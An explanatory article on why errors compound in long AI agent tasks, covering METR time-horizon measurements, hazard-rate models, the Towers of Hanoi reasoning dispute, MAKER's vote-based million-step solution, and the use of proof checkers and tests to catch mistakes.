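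Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that across 26 models, every run had the same result in 83% of the combinations of model and task. If runs were independent and followed a fitted curve, the expected figure would be about 60%. So a model with a 50% chance on two-hour tasks often can't improve its result on a particular task by trying again. A user who knows which kinds of task suit the model can expect it to succeed on those much more than 50% of the time.

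### What repeated runs can add

Zhao proves that the problem is general. Any log-logistic curve with b ≤ 1, and any Weibull curve with k ≤ 1, could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate or from tasks whose hazard rates rise. No amount of data on single runs can rule out either explanation.

Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. In Zhao's model, a task has a difficulty Z, and a run succeeds with probability

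e^(−Z × (t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale and k now describes the hazard within a task. Two independent runs both succeed with the square of this probability, which doubles the exponent. A single run on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long has the same chance of success. The relationship holds for every value of Z, so it also holds for the average over a mixture of tasks, provided that the mixture is the same at every length.

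With a constant hazard rate, the horizon for two successes in a row is therefore half the ordinary horizon. The earlier mixture fits this rule, since two 50-step runs both succeed 57% of the time, the same rate as for one 100-step run. The horizon shrinks by less than half if the hazard rate rises within tasks, and by more than half if it falls.

Zhao applied this to METR's public records of individual runs. For the leading models, the typical estimate implies that the horizon shrinks by a factor of only about 1.4 on METR's newer suite and 1.3 on its original one, which suggests a rising hazard. In earlier work that Zhao cites, Merlet Echavarría found that requiring four successes in a row instead of one shortened the horizon by a factor of about 2.3. A constant hazard would shorten it by a factor of four.

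None of Zhao's main tests showed a falling hazard rate for any model. For all five leading models in the original data and three of the five in the newer data, comparisons of runs launched at different times gave statistically significant evidence against a constant or falling rate. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed on people, this evidence was not significant for any of the ten models.

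The calculation also assumes that a two-hour task is like the first two hours of a longer one. But long tasks in a suite may be harder per minute, and human time may only roughly reflect how hard a task is for a model. Either could make repeated runs agree even if the error rate stays constant during a run. Zhao suggests running the same task at several lengths to settle this, and planting errors to separate self-conditioning from recovery.

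### Human time and difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian allowed for a curved relationship between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty for models. On METR's 228 tasks, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then increased more steeply. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty will continue this trend for tasks that take several weeks or flatten again in places.

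The human times are uncertain as well. A reanalysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty, which widened the confidence intervals on horizons by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all tasks equally changes every model's horizon by the same factor. ErnestScribbler notes that the doubling time could also be wrong if METR assigned more skilled people to harder tasks, which the public data can't test.

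### From minutes to a work week

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The first four rows below come from that release, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
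|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By early March, it had already reached half that. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model completed most of the suite, leaving few tasks that could show where it fails. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

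Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20, adding tasks with much longer estimated human times. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that jobs lasting roughly one work week for a person are now within reach of models such as GPT-6 Astra, and that the length of task within reach doubles about every 3.6 months.

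That doubling time is much shorter than the seven months METR found in 2025 for the period since 2019. But it does not show a recent acceleration, because Time Horizon 1.1 already gave 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for those released since 2024. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. The original suite had given 165 days instead of 131 for models released since 2023, even though most of the models were the same.

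The new suite also includes more open-ended work, where models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Horizons on companies' own work may be far shorter than METR's trend suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons from inside OpenAI and Google with those the trend would suggest for the same models. He finds the suggested horizons 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam derived the METR-style figures from a different index of model ability, so they are not METR's measurements. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no model could complete, for example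 because the request lacks necessary information. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, the 80% horizon would be zero however good the model was at the rest. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to apply METR's horizons directly to messier work.

### What the growth implies about errors

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. If the hazard rate is constant within a task, the chance of failure per minute of human work must then fall by 90% a year. For the horizon to grow from one hour to a 40-hour work week, that chance must fall from 1.2% to 0.03%.

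Errors per tool call need not have fallen by the same factor of 40. If the newer agent does the same work in half as many calls, its error rate per call has fallen by a factor of 20. The improvement on short tasks also depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose a model fails half of its one-hour tasks and its successor has a 40-hour horizon. The successor fails 1.7% of one-hour tasks with a constant hazard, 2.4% with the log-logistic curve and 7.3% with the Weibull. A diagram in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) shows that the same small rise in success lengthens the horizon much more when the curve is flat. Someone who sees only the horizon can therefore easily overestimate how much more reliable a model has become on short tasks.

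The horizon can also grow even if the rate of new errors doesn't fall. In the three-state model of agent runs, better recovery alone made the average run several times longer.

A model may instead learn kinds of task it used to fail every time. This would raise its average success at a given length even if it became no more reliable on tasks it could already do. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, so a developer could have lengthened a model's horizon by training it on such contests. The larger suite makes this harder, but developers do train models heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that it may not have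 sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Lower pretraining loss is unlikely to explain much of the growth. If errors fell in proportion to excess loss, each doubling of the horizon would take about fifty times the computation. A tenfold increase in one year would then take more than 400,000 times the computation, and no developer has come close to adding that much. Either most of the recent growth came from other sources, such as reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better use of tools and tests, or errors on long tasks fall much faster than excess loss does.

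## Keeping errors from accumulating

Tools and tests that catch errors before later steps build on them can let a model complete longer tasks, even if its individual steps get no more reliable. How much they help depends on how often they check the work.

Suppose a task has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently. Only about 0.003% of runs have no errors, so someone who can check only the finished output needs about 37,650 runs on average to get a correct one. With a perfect check after every step, the model repeats only the steps it got wrong and finishes after an average of about 111 step attempts (100/0.9).

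Other intervals fall between these extremes. With a check every m steps, each block of m steps takes 1/pᵐ attempts on average, so a task of n steps takes an average of n/pᵐ step attempts.

| Steps between checks | Average number of step attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 111 |
| 10 | 287 |
| 25 | 1,393 |
| 50 | 19,403 |
| 100 | 3.8 million |

Real checks miss some errors. If a check accepts every correct step and a fraction f of the wrong ones, an accepted step is correct with probability p/(p + (1 − p)f). In the same example, a run is flawless 89% of the time if the check misses 1% of wrong steps, and 33% of the time if it misses 10%. Wrongly rejecting some correct steps does less harm, since it only requires extra attempts.

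### The Towers of Hanoi dispute

In 2025, the Towers of Hanoi, a children's puzzle, became the best-known test of long runs without checks. The player has to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) asked reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight disks, or 255 moves, and putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. They concluded that such models have fundamental limits in reasoning.

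Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models were hitting output length limits or cutting their lists short to stay within them. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials. Lawsen also pointed out that some cases of River Crossing, another puzzle in the study, had no solution.

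The point about River Crossing was right, but output length doesn't explain the failures at eight disks. By Lawsen's own estimate, a 64,000-token limit is enough for 12 or 13 disks. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut off by the limit.

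Compounding errors explain part of the collapse. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of a flawless list of moves, which makes the decline look very steep when plotted against the number of disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles, which is equivalent to a constant accuracy of 99.3% per move. At that accuracy, it would solve about 3% of nine-disk puzzles, and 25 attempts would all fail 43% of the time. But accuracy per move wasn't constant across puzzle sizes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

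Asking for a few moves at a time did not fix this. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asked for the next few moves. The model still failed at around eight disks, and nothing in the setup caught a wrong move before the next request built on it.

### A million moves without an error

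*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 required moves correctly. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no separate reasoning before it answers.

MAKER calls the model separately for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a simple procedure: if the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, which the program copies into the next prompt. Because the prompt leaves out the earlier history, the context doesn't grow, and the error rate per move hardly changed as the researchers added disks.

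For each move, the program collects several replies as votes and stops when one answer has k more votes than any other. It discards every reply that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens instead of trying to extract an answer from it. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

The chance that a vote picks the wrong answer is easy to derive. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins, with j wrong votes and j + k right ones. Its probability is

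p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j

Now swap every vote in the sequence. The wrong answer wins instead, with probability

p^j × (1 − p)^(j+k)

The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever j is. The same ratio therefore holds between the total chances of a right and a wrong decision, and since those add up to 1,

chance of a wrong decision = 1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

The table applies this to a model that gets 99% of moves right.

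| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong decision per move | Average votes per move | Success over 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.04 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.06 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.08 | 99% |

Each increase of 1 in k makes wrong decisions about 99 times rarer, so a task can be about 99 times longer at the same success rate. The number of votes needed per move therefore grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

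Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on a random sample of moves. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong 0.22% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, which implies a 50% horizon of about 315 moves without voting. The formula gives a 0.6% chance of completing all the moves with a lead of 2 and a 99% chance with a lead of 3, so they used 3, at a projected cost of $3,500. The reasoning model o3-mini made slightly fewer errors (0.18%) but would have cost $9,400. The open model gpt-oss-20B was wrong 3.6% of the time and needed a lead of 6, but would have cost $1,700.

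### What voting requires

Dividing a task into steps requires knowing what the steps are and being able to write down everything the next step needs. MAKER received both the procedure and a complete description of the position. Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which the model itself proposes ways to divide a problem and votes on them. With enough votes, it got every multiplication of two five-digit numbers right, and about 95% of those with six digits. This is encouraging, but multiplication is unusually easy to divide into parts.

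Voting among several samples also requires answers that a program can match. This works for single moves because correct ones are identical, but two correct paragraphs almost never are. Matching right answers also become rarer when one vote covers many steps. If each step is right with probability p, the chance of getting all m steps right is pᵐ, so the computation needed to collect enough matching right answers grows exponentially with m.

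The right answer has to be the most likely one at every step, and a high average isn't enough. Suppose that the model is nearly perfect except at one move, where it is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. With a lead of 3, the right answer wins that vote 23% of the time. With a lead of 10 it wins only 2% of the time, because more votes make the more popular answer more certain to win. (If the wrong votes are split among several answers, the right one can win with less than half of them.)

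Finally, the samples must not share their errors. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, and no move was wrong both times. That is weak evidence, because with about 22 errors in each run, independent errors would coincide on only 0.05 moves on average. But in the full run, when the researchers allowed long replies and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independent errors would explain. Discarding long or badly formatted replies removed part of the excess.

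Move 10,241 took 18 votes. In the wrong replies, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk when it was disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. A few lines of code that test whether a move is legal would have rejected those replies immediately. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between deterministic checks and MAKER's "stochastic redundancy", where the evidence for an answer is that random samples agree.

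### Proof checkers and tests

A proof assistant such as Lean checks mathematical proofs deterministically. The model writes each inference in a formal language, and a small program accepts the proof only if every inference follows the rules. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs one of the best uses for language models. It doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model must try again.

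Long proofs consist of many smaller results, and the checker can accept each one separately. A later proof can safely use an accepted result, no matter how many failed attempts came before it. This is close to the case in the top row of the first table, where only the faulty step needs repeating.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a very large example from September, in which Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof took 129 pages. Claude's has about 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. Without checking, a model would need to average only one error per 19 million lines to have an even chance of writing that much without a mistake.

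Even with the checker, Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after the researchers moved the work to a platform that kept a graph of theorem statements, which the agents used to decide what to prove next. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

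The same approach works for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs in search of crashes. The proofs cover every input up to 64 megabytes, rather than only the inputs a fuzz test tries.

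According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

Both projects show that models can now produce very long correct outputs. We can learn little from them about how reliable Claude's steps are before checking, because the finished proofs leave out the attempts that the checker rejected.

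A proof also guarantees only the statement it proves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the software proofs apply to particular entry points and to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A program proven not to crash can still compute the wrong answer. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model of the system and the assumptions. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes.

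Ordinary test suites take less effort than proofs but miss more errors. Repeated attempts make this worse because each wrong attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a test suite accepts every right program and 10% of wrong ones, and the model keeps trying until a program passes. If half of the model's programs are right, 91% of the accepted ones are right. If only 5% are, the figure falls to 34%. A test suite that works well for easy tasks can therefore be misleading for hard ones.

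Checking that each step is valid doesn't ensure progress either. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro try to solve the Towers of Hanoi together, taking turns to propose moves. The pair struggled with as few as four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. A legality check would have accepted every move in those trials, so such a system also needs a limit on steps or a measure of progress.

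### Thinking and self-checking

A model can look for mistakes in its own reasoning without outside rules, but how well this works depends on how hard the problem is. Shojaee and colleagues used a simulator to check every solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered while thinking about the Towers of Hanoi. With up to four disks, it often found a correct solution early and then wasted effort on wrong ones. With five to seven disks, its later solutions were somewhat more accurate than its earlier ones. With eight or more, almost none of its solutions were correct, and on the hardest puzzles it often stuck to an early mistake until its token budget ran out.

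A higher token limit would probably not have helped these models. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models failed, the models began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although most were well below their limits. All of these models are from early 2025, so the difficulty at which models fail will have changed since then.

Self-checking can reveal that something is wrong without revealing what, as a discarded reply from the MAKER run shows. The model treated disk 2 as movable although disk 1 was on top of it, so it found three legal moves where the procedure allows exactly one. It flagged the contradiction, checked for a mistake, and listed the top disk of each peg correctly. Then it made the same error again, and it was still repeating the same reasoning when it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. Because this confusion made the reply too long, MAKER discarded it.

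The 2026 studies of agents are consistent with this. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues annotated, noticing a mistake did little to help agents recover, but in the experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, an honest note from outside helped.

Self-checking therefore seems most useful when the model can compare its answer with something it didn't write, such as a test result, or work out the answer a second way, as the thinking models may have done in the running-sum experiment.

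Even an unreliable self-check can help. If a model gets 99% of steps right, and catches and redoes half of its wrong ones, its chance of a flawless 100-step run rises from 37% to 60%, about the same gain as halving the error rate. A second check of the same kind will add less if it tends to miss the same errors.

### Choosing a method

The best way to keep errors from accumulating depends on whether they vary between attempts. To find out, one can take a few hundred steps from real tasks, run each ten times and compare the answers. The table shows two models that both average 99% accuracy per step on a 100-step task. The first has a 1% chance of error at every step, while the second always gets the same 99 steps right and gives the same wrong answer on the remaining one.

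| Method | Model calls | Success with random errors | Success with one step always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100 | 37% | 0% |
| Votes, with a lead of 2 | about 204 | 99% | 0% |
| Perfect verifier after each step | about 101 with random errors | 100% | 0%, but it shows where the model is stuck |
| A better model with half the average error rate | 100, at a higher price | 61% | 0% or 100%, depending on whether it can do that step |

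Making the steps smaller is usually the first thing to try, because it keeps the context short and makes the other methods easier to use. In Hou and colleagues' repetitive tasks, accuracy collapsed at lengths between 7 and 344 items, far below what the models' context windows can hold. Smaller steps fail when a step's prompt leaves out something that matters, such as a decision made 50 steps earlier, and they don't help much if the hard part is deciding what the steps should be.

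If a program can judge a step, using it as a verifier is generally better than majority voting. A verifier needs only one right answer, even if wrong ones are more common, and it can accept right answers that look different. But what it checks may differ from what the user wants, so people should inspect a sample of the outputs it accepts, especially on tasks where the model needed many attempts.

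Voting works well for short answers that a program can compare but not verify, such as a figure read from a document. It fails without warning when the samples share a mistake, because the wrong answer then wins quickly and by a wide margin. Rewording the prompt between samples or mixing models may reduce shared mistakes, though Meyerson and colleagues leave this for future work.

A better model is the obvious choice when the current one keeps giving the same wrong answer or plans badly. By itself, it only extends the length of task it can finish, because its remaining errors still compound. It can also save money by reducing the number of votes needed. GPT-4.1 nano, which got 36% of moves wrong, would have needed a lead of 29 votes to solve the 20-disk puzzle, at a projected cost of $41,900. That is about twelve times the projected cost of GPT-4.1 mini, although nano's price per token was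 a quarter of mini's.
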